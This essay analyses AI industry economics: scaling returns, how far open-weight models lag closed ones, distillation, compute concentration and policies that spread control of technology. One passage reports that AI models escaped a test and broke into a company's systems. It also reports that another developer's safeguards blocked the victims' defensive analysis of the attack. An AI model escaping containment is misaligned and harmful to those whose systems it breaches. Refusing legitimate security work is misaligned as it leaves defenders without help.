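
Training a language model with ten times the compute lowers its loss by 11 per cent. Lowering it by another 11 per cent takes another tenfold increase, and halving it takes about a million times the compute. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that training smaller models on more text was more efficient, but each further gain of the same size still required multiplying the compute.

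Tests of what models can do show a similar pattern. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024. OpenAI's compute meanwhile grew about fourfold each year. Steady gains therefore required exponentially growing inputs, even though algorithms also improved.

A laboratory spends revenue, which can rise much faster than its score. Treating the score as the laboratory's resources would give a growth exponent far below 1, which could be too low.

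One reason is that small error rates compound over long jobs. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), uses a scale on which 400 extra points multiply a model's odds of solving a task by ten. Suppose a model must get 100 steps right to complete a job, and its odds of success on each step are 10 to 1. It completes the job about once in 14,000 attempts. With 400 more points, it succeeds 37 per cent of the time, and with another 400, about 90 per cent. The two gains are equal on the scale, and each might require the same multiple of compute, but together they turn a useless product into one that can replace a day's work.

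Competition has a similar effect. A trading firm that predicts prices slightly better than its rivals can take most of the profit, and an attacker needs to be only slightly better than the defender to get into a network.

A simple calculation shows what this means for the growth exponent. Suppose ten times the compute adds 10 points to a laboratory's score, every 10 points multiply its revenue by k, and it spends a fixed share of revenue on more compute. Its revenue is then proportional to C raised to the power log₁₀ k, and so is its growth:

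p = log₁₀ k

If 10 points multiply revenue by 5, p is 0.7. If they multiply it by 10, p is 1, and if they multiply it by 20, p is 1.3, close to the value in Buterin's example. The scaling law is the same in all three cases. It gives the compute needed to gain a point, while p also depends on how much a point raises revenue.

Nobody has measured k. Epoch reports that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from 9 billion to 30 billion dollars in the first quarter of 2026. In about the same period, its best ECI score rose from 150 to 155. That looks like a very high k, but customers were still discovering what coding agents could do and might have bought more even if the models had stayed the same. k also depends on the alternatives, because a laboratory cannot charge much for a model if a nearly equal one is free to download.

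Comparisons between laboratories show that a model's performance depends on knowledge as well as spending. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train and gives it a score of 147 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in the same month, July 2025, scored 146 with about a hundredth of the compute. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with about an eighth of Grok 4's compute. The compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are speculative, and Alibaba may have tuned its model for public tests, but compute alone didn't decide the ranking.

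### How far behind the open models are

Qwen3-235B is an open-weight model, which anyone can download for free. The gap between such models and the best closed ones is the closest thing the industry has to a direct measure of diffusion.

Epoch estimated how far open models lagged behind closed ones on each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026. For each day, it took the open model with the best ECI score so far and found the most recent date on which the leading closed model had not been significantly better. The lag averaged four months, compared with three months in Epoch's previous estimate, which covered January 2023 to October 2025. The average gap in score rose from about 7 points to 8 between the two periods.

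"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard, since it counts a probable loss as a tie. When Epoch required the open model to have the higher score, the lag for 2026 rose to six months. That is more consistent with the 8-point gap, since the frontier advances 14 points a year and takes nearly seven months to gain 8 points.

The true lag may be longer still. Epoch warns that open models tend to do worse on private tests, plausibly because their developers tune them harder for public ones. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, did about as well as American models from two months earlier on the tests its developer chose to report. CAISI, which chose its tests in advance and included some private ones, put it eight months behind. V4 Pro scored 74 per cent to Anthropic's Opus 4.6's 79 on a well-known public test of software engineering, but 44 to 60 on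 a private one that CAISI had built.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well AI models find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026 by the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the best closed models from four months earlier on 70 short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers this weaker evidence because it has fewer long tests than short ones. AISI had previously measured lags of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

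AISI also cautions that two closed models made unusually large jumps in cyber skill in April 2026, and that open models might not repeat those jumps as quickly. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on cyber skills.

| Measured by | Open-weight models | Skills | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | General | 3 |
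| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General | 4 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | 6 |
| AISI | Released January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6–10 |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, 2026 | Cyber | 4–7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cyber | 6–7 |

The choice of test affects the estimates more than the passage of time does, so comparisons between rows from different institutes mean little. All the estimates are under a year, which is short compared with the decade that Arkwright's water frame took to reach France. An open model took more than a year to match GPT-4 on one set of machine-learning problems, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, so diffusion has probably sped up since 2023.

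An open model can be only a few months behind closed models and still score well below the best one. When GLM-5.2 came out, it scored 51 on another index, the same as a closed model from 3.4 months earlier (yaroslavvb, 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?*), but the best closed model had already reached 60. The 3.4-month lag is measured from the model GLM-5.2 matched, so it doesn't reflect this nine-point gap.

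### How often the lead changes hands

Leaders can also learn from one another. On Epoch's published scores, Google and OpenAI took first place on the ECI from each other six times in less than a year. Google took the lead with Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, OpenAI with o3 in April, Google with Gemini 3 Pro in November, OpenAI with GPT-5.2 in December, Google with Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, and OpenAI with GPT-5.4 Pro in March. In mid-September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led with 166 points, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with 164.

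Some of these changes may be noise. GPT-5.2 beat Gemini 3 Pro by 0.3 points, and the uncertainty around each score is about 10 points wide. Even so, the pattern is the opposite of what strong feedback produces in the urn models, where the lead changes less often as the numbers grow. In this industry, the longest lead came early. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that it belonged to GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023.

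This is good evidence against a runaway lead in the quality of released models, but it doesn't show that smaller companies can catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are also the three laboratories with the most compute in Epoch's estimates for the end of 2025.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs, is one way for a follower to catch up. The follower sends the leader's model a very large number of questions, keeps the good answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. If the answers include the reasoning, the follower gets worked solutions that the leader's model learned to produce through expensive trial and error. In the two-actor equation, distillation raises the catch-up rate, and it continues to do so as the leader advances, because the follower can train on the outputs of each new model that goes on sale.

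AI developers' terms of service forbid customers to use a model's answers to train competing models. Developers also look for suspicious patterns of use and close the accounts involved. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it showed users a summary of the reasoning and hid the full version, partly for competitive reasons. Anthropic said in February 2026 that three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That is an accusation by a competitor, but it suggests that developers struggle to stop competitors from collecting a model's answers when millions of people can buy access to it.

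What a follower learns through distillation depends on which requests the leader's model answers. Moonshot's Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 on preliminary cyber tests by CAISI and AISI but remained well behind the leading American models, and The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Closed models refuse many requests for help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs would have few examples to learn from. Outsiders can't distill a model that its developer never releases.

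### What a download leaves behind

Anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without Z.ai's permission, and one copy is cheap to use. AISI estimates that a long simulated attack cost 46 dollars with GLM-5.2 and just over a dollar with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about 85 dollars for similar closed models. However, running a million copies also requires data centres.

The five laboratories in Epoch's comparison, including Meta's and SpaceXAI, used well under half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI using 10 to 15 per cent. Much of the rest ran recommendation systems and other companies' services, so plenty of compute remains outside the leading laboratories. But chips tend to go to whoever can pay most. SpaceXAI, which had fallen behind in customers, has agreed to rent its entire Colossus 1 data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, to Anthropic, which was pulling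 ahead. Anthropic will pay up to 15 billion dollars a year for Colossus 1 and part of a second site.

Some chips are smuggled into China, as machinery was once smuggled out of Britain. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, and Epoch takes this gap as a sign of smuggling. The gap of about $3 billion would pay for a large data centre, but it is small compared with the industry's yearly spending on chips and data centres, which is approaching $1 trillion.

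Capital is just as unequal. OpenAI expects to spend about 50 billion dollars on compute in 2026, more than 400 times Z.ai's entire revenue in 2025. Z.ai can also raise money from investors, though. Its market value rose from 7 billion dollars to about 65 billion within months of going public in January 2026, so investors are willing to back a follower if they think it can catch up.

User data mostly stay with the company that serves the users, so a company that releases its model openly can lose data to others who run it. Someone who runs GLM-5.2 on a private machine sends nothing back to Z.ai, so Z.ai doesn't learn from the model's failures there. A closed laboratory that sells access to its model can see nearly every question users ask, subject to its privacy promises.

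Outsiders cannot measure the leading laboratories' unreleased systems. The ECI covers only models with enough public test results, and Epoch notes that closed laboratories sometimes hold back their best models for safety or competitive reasons. If a laboratory uses a better model for its own research than it sells, the lag measured from public models understates its lead by an unknown amount.

### Where the lead has widened

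The lead in compute among the top laboratories is small and has probably narrowed. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.1 times as much compute as Google DeepMind, a difference well within the margin of error. Anthropic had about two-thirds as much as OpenAI, and Epoch thinks Anthropic has been catching up.

The gap between these laboratories and everyone else has widened. OpenAI more than quadrupled its compute in 2025, while the world total tripled. Ownership of chips has also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63 per cent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and 71 per cent by the end of 2025. The ratio of their combined compute to that of all other owners rose from 1.7 to 2.4 in less than two years. With the scale advantage in Buterin's example, the same rise would take about 36 years.

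Those five companies make decisions separately, and they rent much of their compute to others, including their competitors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the industry's supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, because efficient firms also gain market share by serving customers well.

Revenue has diverged even faster. Z.ai has doubled its revenue every year since 2022, but Anthropic's grew about tenfold in 2025. The lead in model quality has changed much less. It widened slightly on Epoch's general index, by about as much as the uncertainty in the estimates, and narrowed on AISI's cyber tests, at least until the summer of 2026. Followers' models have stayed within months of the frontier, but followers have fallen further behind in the resources to run and improve them. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026),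 in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, think the best open models can now do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If customers agree, the revenue gap may start to close.

The industry most resembles the growth model discussed earlier in which the fixed cost keeps rising. Laboratories that can pay for the next generation of AI systems stay close to one another, while the rest fall behind. This could leave a few large companies of similar size, or each generation could push out another company until only one is left.

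Three years of data are not enough to distinguish these outcomes, since even a decade was too short in the earlier table. OpenAI has disclosed its total power capacity for only three year-ends, and one strong open model can change the estimated lag by months. Growth so far has also depended heavily on investors, so it reflects their expectations as well as what each laboratory earns from its size.

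Compute may provide a clearer test fairly soon. In a simple illustration from Epoch, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the world's AI compute and quadruple theirs every year while the total triples, which would give them about 80 per cent within five years. After that, they could not grow much faster than the supply of chips, and neither could gain much share without taking it from the other.

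## Sharing use, sharing control, and the measures that force diffusion

A bank that runs its customer service on a downloaded copy of GLM-5.2 may get much the same work out of AI as a bank that pays for access to Claude. But only the first bank can carry on as before if the developer raises its price, changes the model or closes the account. Buterin thinks this difference matters more than it used to. In his December essay, he accepts that ideas spread more easily than ever but argues that closed products keep control from spreading with them. Diffusion of control here means that others gain the power to inspect, modify and run a technology themselves, not only to use it on its owner's terms.

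### Four ways to pass on a technology

Someone who bought a spinning machine in 1820 could take it apart, repair it, alter it and, with enough skill, build another. The maker could not stop it working once he had sold it. The sale therefore weakened two premises of Buterin's argument. Some of the leader's knowledge reached the buyer (premise 4), and the leader's wealth gave him no control over machines he had already sold (premise 6).

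A locked phone gives its owner much less. Rivals can still open the case and study the circuit boards, so some knowledge of the hardware gets out. But the phone runs only an operating system with a digital signature that only its maker can produce. Since 1998, American law has generally forbidden anyone to supply tools for breaking such locks, though it lets owners break the locks on their own phones for certain purposes. The maker can also charge a commission on what people buy through the phone, so its customers keep adding to its resources, as premise 2 requires.

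A customer who uses an AI model through an interface has no copy of the model, and the developer can refuse requests. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, faced this problem in July 2026, after OpenAI models escaped from a test and broke into its systems. According to Brookings' *Why open weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, it first tried to analyse the attack with Anthropic's models, but their safeguards blocked much of the work because they treated studying an attack like launching one. Hugging Face then turned to a version of GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The cryptocurrency policy group Coin Center points out in *America Should Out-Open China* that this meant the stolen credentials in the evidence never had to leave the company.

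Governments can cut off access too. Coin Center cites a Reuters report that the American Secretary of State, Marco Rubio, told diplomats to play down foreign worries about AI "kill switches". The American government has also sided with developers against customers who use distillation to learn from a closed model. Bloomberg Government's *US Seeks to Halt US AI Model 'Exploitation' by Chinese Rivals* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the White House promised to help developers share information and detect such copying.

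Anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it, retrain it and pass it on, and the developer can't take it back. The Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* distinguishes open-weight models from open-source ones, which also come with the training data and code that others need to build something similar. People who have only the weights can modify the current model but depend on someone else to build the next one.

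Most of them also have to rent chips, and either the owner of the chips or a government with power over the owner can end the lease. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* describes an American rule that requires suppliers to get permission before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The limit is equivalent to about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, enough to run a model for many users but far too few to train a leading one.

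| What changes hands | What the recipient can do | What others can still do | Main effect on the argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that comes apart | Use, repair, alter and copy it | Nothing | Weakens premises 4 and 6 |
| A locked phone | Use it, study the hardware | The maker can change the software and charge commission | Weakens 4 a little, supports 2 and 6 |
| Answers from an AI model | Use them, learn from them against the rules | The developer can refuse, charge more or cut off access | Weakens 4 a little, supports 2 and 6 |
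| Weights on rented chips | Use, alter and copy the model | The owner of the chips can end the lease | Weakens 4, shifts 6 to whoever controls the chips |

A follower can benefit from using the leader's AI without controlling it. In the version of Buterin's example where the follower grows at 5 per cent and the leader at 6.05, renting the leader's AI might raise the follower's growth to 6 per cent, which would almost stop the lead from widening. But the follower would keep the extra growth only as long as the leader allowed it. Shared use can therefore slow the drift while giving the leader more power over the follower.

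Buterin's claim about control is true of phones and online services, but less so of technology in general. The spinning mule that reached Philadelphia in 1783 was completely open to inspection, but nobody there could put it together. An AI model's weights are far easier to copy than any machine, since the copy is perfect and takes a few hours. Whether control of AI models spreads depends mostly on whether developers keep publishing the weights.

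### Why private property may not give the best result

Buterin credits Glen Weyl's economics with persuading him that strict property rights are not the best policy when returns rise faster than size. Weyl's argument starts from an old difficulty with prices. Economists usually want a price to equal marginal cost, the cost of serving one more customer, because a higher price turns away people who would gladly have paid what it costs to serve them. In RadicalxChange's *Why I Am Not A Capitalist* (2019), written for the movement he founded, Weyl points out that with increasing returns such a price doesn't cover average cost. If an operation has a fixed cost F and each unit costs a further c, the average cost of q units is

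c + F/q

This is always above c, so a firm that sells everything at c makes a loss of exactly F.

Suppose a program costs 10 million dollars to write and nothing to copy. Half a million people would pay up to 30 dollars for it, and another half a million would pay up to 5. At 30 dollars, the developer takes in 15 million and makes a profit of 5 million, but turns away half a million people it could have served at no extra cost. At 5 dollars, it serves everybody and loses 5 million. At zero, the marginal cost, it also serves everybody but loses the full 10 million.

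The economist Harold Hotelling proposed in 1938 that governments should pay the fixed costs of things like bridges and railways out of taxes and charge users only the marginal cost. Coase objected in 1946 that if users never have to cover the whole cost, nobody finds out whether the bridge was worth building. Weyl has an answer to this, which the Foresight Institute's *Social Technology for a Political Economy of Increasing Returns* sets out. People show what they value by giving money to projects, and a fund tops up the gifts so that each project receives the square of the sum of the square roots of the gifts. A hundred people who give a dollar each raise 10,000 dollars for their project, while one person who gives 100 dollars raises only 100. Some of the matching money could come from rising land values, since a good school pushes up the price of the houses around it. (The formula is open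 to cheating, because one donor who poses as a hundred people also turns 100 dollars into 10,000.)

RadicalxChange (2019) applies the argument to networks and data, and concludes that treating them as private property "inevitably leads to monopoly". "Inevitably" is too strong, since several AI companies with large economies of scale still compete fiercely. Guggenberger (2026), in *The Platform Property Paradox*, makes the point more carefully for platforms such as Amazon and Facebook. A network grows more valuable as people join it, and the law gives the platform something close to a property right to shut others out, so the platform keeps returns that its users created together.

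This is a good argument for intervention, but it supports less than Buterin needs. The scale advantage from a fixed cost fades as actors grow, so a fixed cost can justify a subsidy even without any drift towards a single controller. The argument also favours cheap use, which need not give users control. A government could pay a developer to offer a closed model to everyone for free. This would completely solve Hotelling's problem, but the developer could still cut off the whole country's access.

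### Copyleft and the company with the data centres

Copyleft does spread control. Its best-known licence, the GPL, requires people who change a program to share their code once they distribute the new version. In 2003, for example, programmers noticed that a popular Linksys wireless router ran on Linux, which is under the GPL. Linksys had to publish its code, and volunteers used it to write replacement software that now runs on hundreds of models from many manufacturers.

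Buterin likes copyleft because it favours nobody in particular and needs no planner to set its terms, whereas governments tend to force the kinds of diffusion that suit local political and commercial interests. Copyleft acts on premise 4 of the argument from scale. It also answers a serious objection to openness, that shared work may help the leader most.

In "Profiting from Technological Innovation" (1986), the economist David Teece explained why it might. An invention earns money only when combined with other assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair services. If rivals can copy the invention, the profit goes to whoever has those assets. The British company EMI launched the CT scanner in the early 1970s, but it was poorly placed to provide the training and maintenance that hospitals needed. American firms that could, above all General Electric, soon took over the market, and EMI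 left the business within about eight years of the launch.

Cloud companies have done something similar with open software. Elastic gave away its search engine, Elasticsearch, under a permissive licence, which allowed Amazon, a much larger company, to sell it as a service from its own data centres and compete with Elastic. When Elastic tightened the licence in 2021, Amazon kept developing the software from the last open version.

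Suppose a leader improves some shared code by 2 per cent and a follower improves it by 0.2 per cent. Under a permissive licence, the leader can take the follower's improvement and keep its own private, so the leader gains 2.2 per cent and the follower 0.2. Under copyleft, both gain 2.2 per cent, so the lead stays the same instead of widening.

It does so only if the leader's use triggers the licence. A company that runs a program on its own servers isn't distributing it, so the ordinary GPL imposes no obligations on the company. A stricter licence, the AGPL, also covers programs that people use over a network, but it doesn't stop a cloud company from selling the program unchanged. *Intolerance Copyleft Definition* (2023) traces how small software companies responded with licences that forbid competing services, and argues that they would have done better to extend copyleft. In 2018 MongoDB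 tried a version of that, with a licence that requires anyone who offers its database as a service to publish the software that runs the service too. Even this wouldn't oblige Amazon to share its data centres, which Teece would call the complementary asset.

A strong leader can also avoid the shared code. Apple objected to the terms of the GPL's third version, so it stayed with old releases of several programs and funded permissively licensed replacements. Buterin acknowledges that copyleft makes the most difference to developers who are undecided about sharing their code. It makes less difference to a company far ahead of everyone else, which could write most of the shared code itself. Copyleft is also harder to apply to AI because it relies on copyright, and it remains unsettled whether copyright protects model weights or whether a model trained on copyleft code has to follow the licence.

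### Connecting to the leader, with or without permission

For many products, the main advantage of size is a larger network of users, which copyleft doesn't change. Suppose 90 million people use one messaging service and 10 million use another. If the two don't connect, a new customer can reach nine times as many people on the larger one. If they do connect, customers of either can reach 100 million. Interoperability rules therefore act on premise 1, because they let small actors share an advantage that would otherwise belong to the largest.

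Some rules do this only for a small part of the product. Since the end of 2024, new phones in the European Union have had to charge through a USB-C socket, which any company can build. The rule, one of Buterin's examples, ended Apple's use of its own connector but left Apple in control of the rest of the phone. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, and among other things requires WhatsApp to connect to smaller messaging services that request it. The first two, the little-known BirdyChat and Haiket, joined only in late 2025. Signal, a better-known rival, had declined because it thought the connection would weaken its users' privacy.

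Rules on bank data have done more. Many countries now require banks to share a customer's records with another company if the customer asks. In "Customer Data Access and Fintech Entry" (2025), Tania Babina and colleagues found that investment in financial start-ups rose after governments adopted such policies. A start-up that can see an applicant's bank history doesn't need decades of its own records to judge a loan. Countries that adopt these rules may already be friendlier to start-ups, though, so the rules may not explain the whole increase.

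A competitor can also connect without permission. The writer Cory Doctorow calls this adversarial interoperability, and Buterin recommends it in December. Its great success is the personal computer. IBM built its first PC in 1981 mostly from parts that anyone could buy, but it held the copyright on the BIOS, a small program that linked the hardware to the operating system. Rivals got around the copyright by using two teams. One studied IBM's program and wrote down exactly what it did, without copying any of its code. The other, which had never seen that code, wrote a new program from the description. By the end of the decade, makers of compatible machines were outselling IBM.

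IBM couldn't change how its computers worked after it had sold them, but the owner of an online service can change the service while customers are using it. In December 2023 a small company called Beeper released an app that let Android phones exchange messages with iPhones over Apple's network. Apple blocked it within days, Beeper found another way in, Apple blocked that too, and Beeper gave up by the end of the month. Connecting to a product without the maker's permission works best when the customer controls the product, so it becomes harder in exactly the markets where Buterin thinks people need it most. Legal protection for such connections would help only if the law also stopped the larger company from changing its service to keep others out.

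### Compulsory licences and the incentive to invent

A patent publishes an invention, which spreads the idea, but leaves the owner in control of who may use it. A compulsory licence lets others use it without the owner's consent.

The largest experiment with such licences came from an American antitrust case against the Bell System, which ran most of the country's telephones and made its own equipment. In the settlement of January 1956, Bell agreed to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without charge and to stay out of other industries. In "How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation" (2020), Martin Watzinger and colleagues compared how often later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited other companies' similar patents. Other inventors built on Bell's patents about 17 per cent more in the first five years than they otherwise would have, and young and small companies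 accounted for most of the increase.

All of the increase came from outside telecommunications. Within telecommunications, the licences had no measurable effect, because Bell still owned the network and bought its equipment from itself. A rival could now make a better telephone exchange, but had nobody to sell it to. This supports Konwinski's worry about openness without the means to use it. The decree made premise 4 false in some industries, but not in the one Bell controlled.

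Petra Moser and Alessandra Voena studied a harsher case in "Compulsory Licensing" (2012). During the First World War, the United States seized German companies' patents and licensed them to American companies. Using data on nearly 130,000 chemical patents, they compared narrow fields where Americans had received these licences with fields where they hadn't, and found that American invention rose by about 20 per cent in the licensed fields. The increase didn't show clearly until the late 1920s. Like the French ironworkers, the Americans had permission to use the technology long before they had the skill to do so.

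Neither study gives much support to the usual objection to forced sharing, that people won't invent what they can't keep. Jörg Baten, Nicola Bianchi and Moser studied the German side in "Compulsory Licensing and Innovation" (2017) and found that German inventors took out about 28 per cent more patents in the fields where they had lost their American rights. New competition may have pushed them to invent more.

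But both seizures were unexpected and covered existing inventions. A company that expects to lose its next invention might respond differently, and so might one without Bell's guaranteed income, since telephone customers paid for Bell's laboratories whatever happened to its patents. The evidence suggests that a government can occasionally open up a leader's existing inventions without much harm, but it doesn't show what would happen if governments did so every year.

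Forced sharing can still serve Buterin's purpose if it somewhat weakens the incentive to invent. If it makes the leader invent less without making followers invent less, the lead narrows, although the world gets richer more slowly. If it discourages followers as well, everyone loses and the lead remains. A rule that applies only to very large actors is therefore safer than one that applies to all.

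### Workers who take their knowledge with them

Buterin supports banning non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival for a period after they leave, because a ban makes companies share their workers' unwritten knowledge. He lists this among recent policies that force diffusion. The United States does not prohibit these agreements, although he writes that it does. The Federal Trade Commission adopted a nationwide ban in April 2024, but a federal court in Texas set it aside that August, two weeks before it would have taken effect. The commission appealed, then dropped the appeal in September 2025 under new leadership.

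Some states have their own bans, which provide most of the evidence. Michigan accidentally repealed its ban in 1985, when it rewrote a larger law. In "Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment" (2009), Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that inventors there then changed employers about 8 per cent less often than inventors in comparable states. Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei later studied changes in many states' laws and estimated that when a state makes non-competes easier to enforce, an average-sized change reduces patenting by 16 to 19 per cent over the following ten years. If companies needed non-competes to make research worthwhile, patenting should have gone up.

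California has refused to enforce non-competes since 1872, and OpenAI and Anthropic are both based there. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and no non-compete kept them from starting a rival. In Britain, where courts enforce non-competes, Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some staff to ones lasting up to a year. Open models are only months behind closed ones, so a year would be long enough for much of what a researcher knows to go out of date.

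Free movement of staff can also favour the leader, which can afford to hire its followers' best people. In 2025 Meta recruited researchers from several rivals with offers that reportedly reached hundreds of millions of dollars. A ban on non-competes weakens premise 4 only if the leader loses more knowledge than it gains.

### Technology in exchange for a market

China's technology-transfer rules, another of Buterin's examples, depend on the size of its market. From 1994, a foreign carmaker that wanted to build cars in China had to form a joint venture with a Chinese company and could own at most half of it. "Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading" (2020), by Jie Bai, Panle Barwick, Shengmao Cao and Shanjun Li, tests whether Chinese companies learned from their own partners by checking whether both partners' cars had the same strengths. A Chinese company whose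 partner made fuel-efficient cars tended to get better at fuel efficiency, and one whose partner made good engines tended to get better at engines. Workers who changed jobs and suppliers who served both sides carried much of the knowledge.

The effect was small, however. Between 2001 and 2014, partnerships accounted for about 8 per cent of the improvement in quality at the Chinese companies that had them. Most of the rest presumably came from learning that didn't require a joint venture, such as hiring engineers, buying parts from the same suppliers and taking competitors' cars apart.

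A law that took effect in 2020 forbids Chinese officials from forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, and the limit on foreign ownership of carmakers ended in 2022. American officials have long said that the pressure continues informally. Technology-transfer and ownership rules are of no use to a small country, because carmakers accepted them only since China was too large a market to give up. The largest country can drive the hardest bargain, and if the leader uses its market to collect its followers' inventions, the same policy makes premise 4 more true.

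### Taxing what stays closed

Weyl and the legal scholar Eric Posner propose changing the rules of ownership. Their *Property Is Only Another Name for Monopoly* (2017) argues that every owner has a little of the monopoly power that patents give, because an owner can hold out for a high price even when someone else could make better use of the property. Their remedy, which draws on an idea of the economist Arnold Harberger, would require owners to declare the value of what they own, pay a yearly tax on that value, and sell to anyone who offers that price. Buterin reviewed their book on the idea sympathetically in *On Radical Markets* (2018), and in December 2025 he suggested Harberger taxes on intellectual property.

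Suppose a patent is worth v to its owner, who declares a price p. The chance that someone buys it within the year is q(p), which falls as p rises, and the tax rate is τ. Over one year the owner expects

q(p) p + (1 − q(p)) v − τ p

An owner who pays no tax gains by asking for more than v, while one who pays a very high tax gains by asking for less. The owner does best to declare the true value when the tax rate τ equals q(v), the chance of finding a buyer at that value. If one patent in twenty would find such a buyer each year, the right rate is 5 per cent, and the owner of a patent worth 10 million dollars pays half a million a year.

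That is a heavy tax on invention. At an interest rate of 5 per cent, an annual tax of 5 per cent of the declared value halves what a patent is worth to an owner who never sells. Posner and Weyl know this and recommend a lower rate, which makes owners somewhat less honest about the values they declare but encourages more investment.

A worse problem, given Buterin's argument, is that the tax moves a patent to whoever will pay most. If the largest actor gains most from each idea, it will often be the buyer. The patent then changes hands without becoming any more open, and the tax could speed up the drift it was meant to prevent. A public fund could avoid this by buying important patents at their declared price and letting everyone use them. France did something similar in 1839, when it gave Louis Daguerre a pension for his method of photography and made the method free to everyone except in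 England, where he had patented it. But secrets such as unreleased model weights would fall outside this scheme unless the law made their owners declare them too.

Another of Buterin's December suggestions fits his argument better because it directly targets what he objects to. He proposes a tax modeled on the EU's carbon border tax, which would rise with how closed a product is and fall to zero for makers who share their technology. Somebody would still have to measure how closed each product is, and a leader strong enough to do without the taxed market could refuse to sell there.

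### The dispute over open weights in 2026

These questions became urgent in Washington in July 2026 because Chinese companies were giving away AI models that seemed to be catching up with American ones. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reported that the Trump administration accused Moonshot that month of copying an Anthropic model by distillation, and in the same week defended open-weight models in general. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*, citing the New York Times, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had pushed for restrictions on Chinese rivals on national security grounds. Executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would lock in their position.

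Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and others published a letter on 24 July asking the government to keep open models available. OpenAI signed it. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* reports that Anthropic didn't, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said three days later that he opposed a blanket ban and preferred controls based on a model's capabilities and the risk of misuse. Nvidia's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, argues that customers need models they can adapt and run wherever they like, so that no supplier can lock them in. It also concedes that developers can't control weights once they have released them.

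Self-interest explains much of who took which side. Yoav Artzi's *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) notes that open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, while Nvidia gains if many small developers buy chips and none grows large enough to design its own. Artzi, a Cornell professor who discloses that he also works for Google DeepMind, thinks both camps avoid the question of money. Volunteers can write software in their spare time, but training a large model requires paying for hardware and electricity. If open models rely on distillation, they depend partly on the closed companies' spending.

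The incentive objection applies here too, with larger sums at stake. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategy, suggested that open models would lead to "full AI communism". Coin Center replied that the internet also needed enormous investment in cables and data centres, while its core software stayed open and investors made their money from services and equipment. By this argument, if selling access to models can no longer pay for the next one, someone who profits from AI in another way will pay. This may well be right, but it moves the profit to companies with chips, data centres and customers, which are the complementary assets in Teece's account. Open weights could then break up the concentration in models but increase it in hardware.

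In August the White House adopted a voluntary review of powerful models before release. The review covers only closed models, CNN's Hadas Gold reported. The government was using slower measures to counter Chinese models. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) lists procurement rules, threats of trade restrictions, and public pressure on American companies that use Chinese models.

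China's government then began to reconsider what its own companies give away. Xi Jinping had called for both openness and "security and controllability" in a July speech, and Webster (2026) judged in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing hadn't decided how to balance them. On 16 October, the government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to Shivam, in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the controls would cover the core technology of models that took at least 10²⁶ operations to train, have at least two trillion parameters or rank among the world's top ten.

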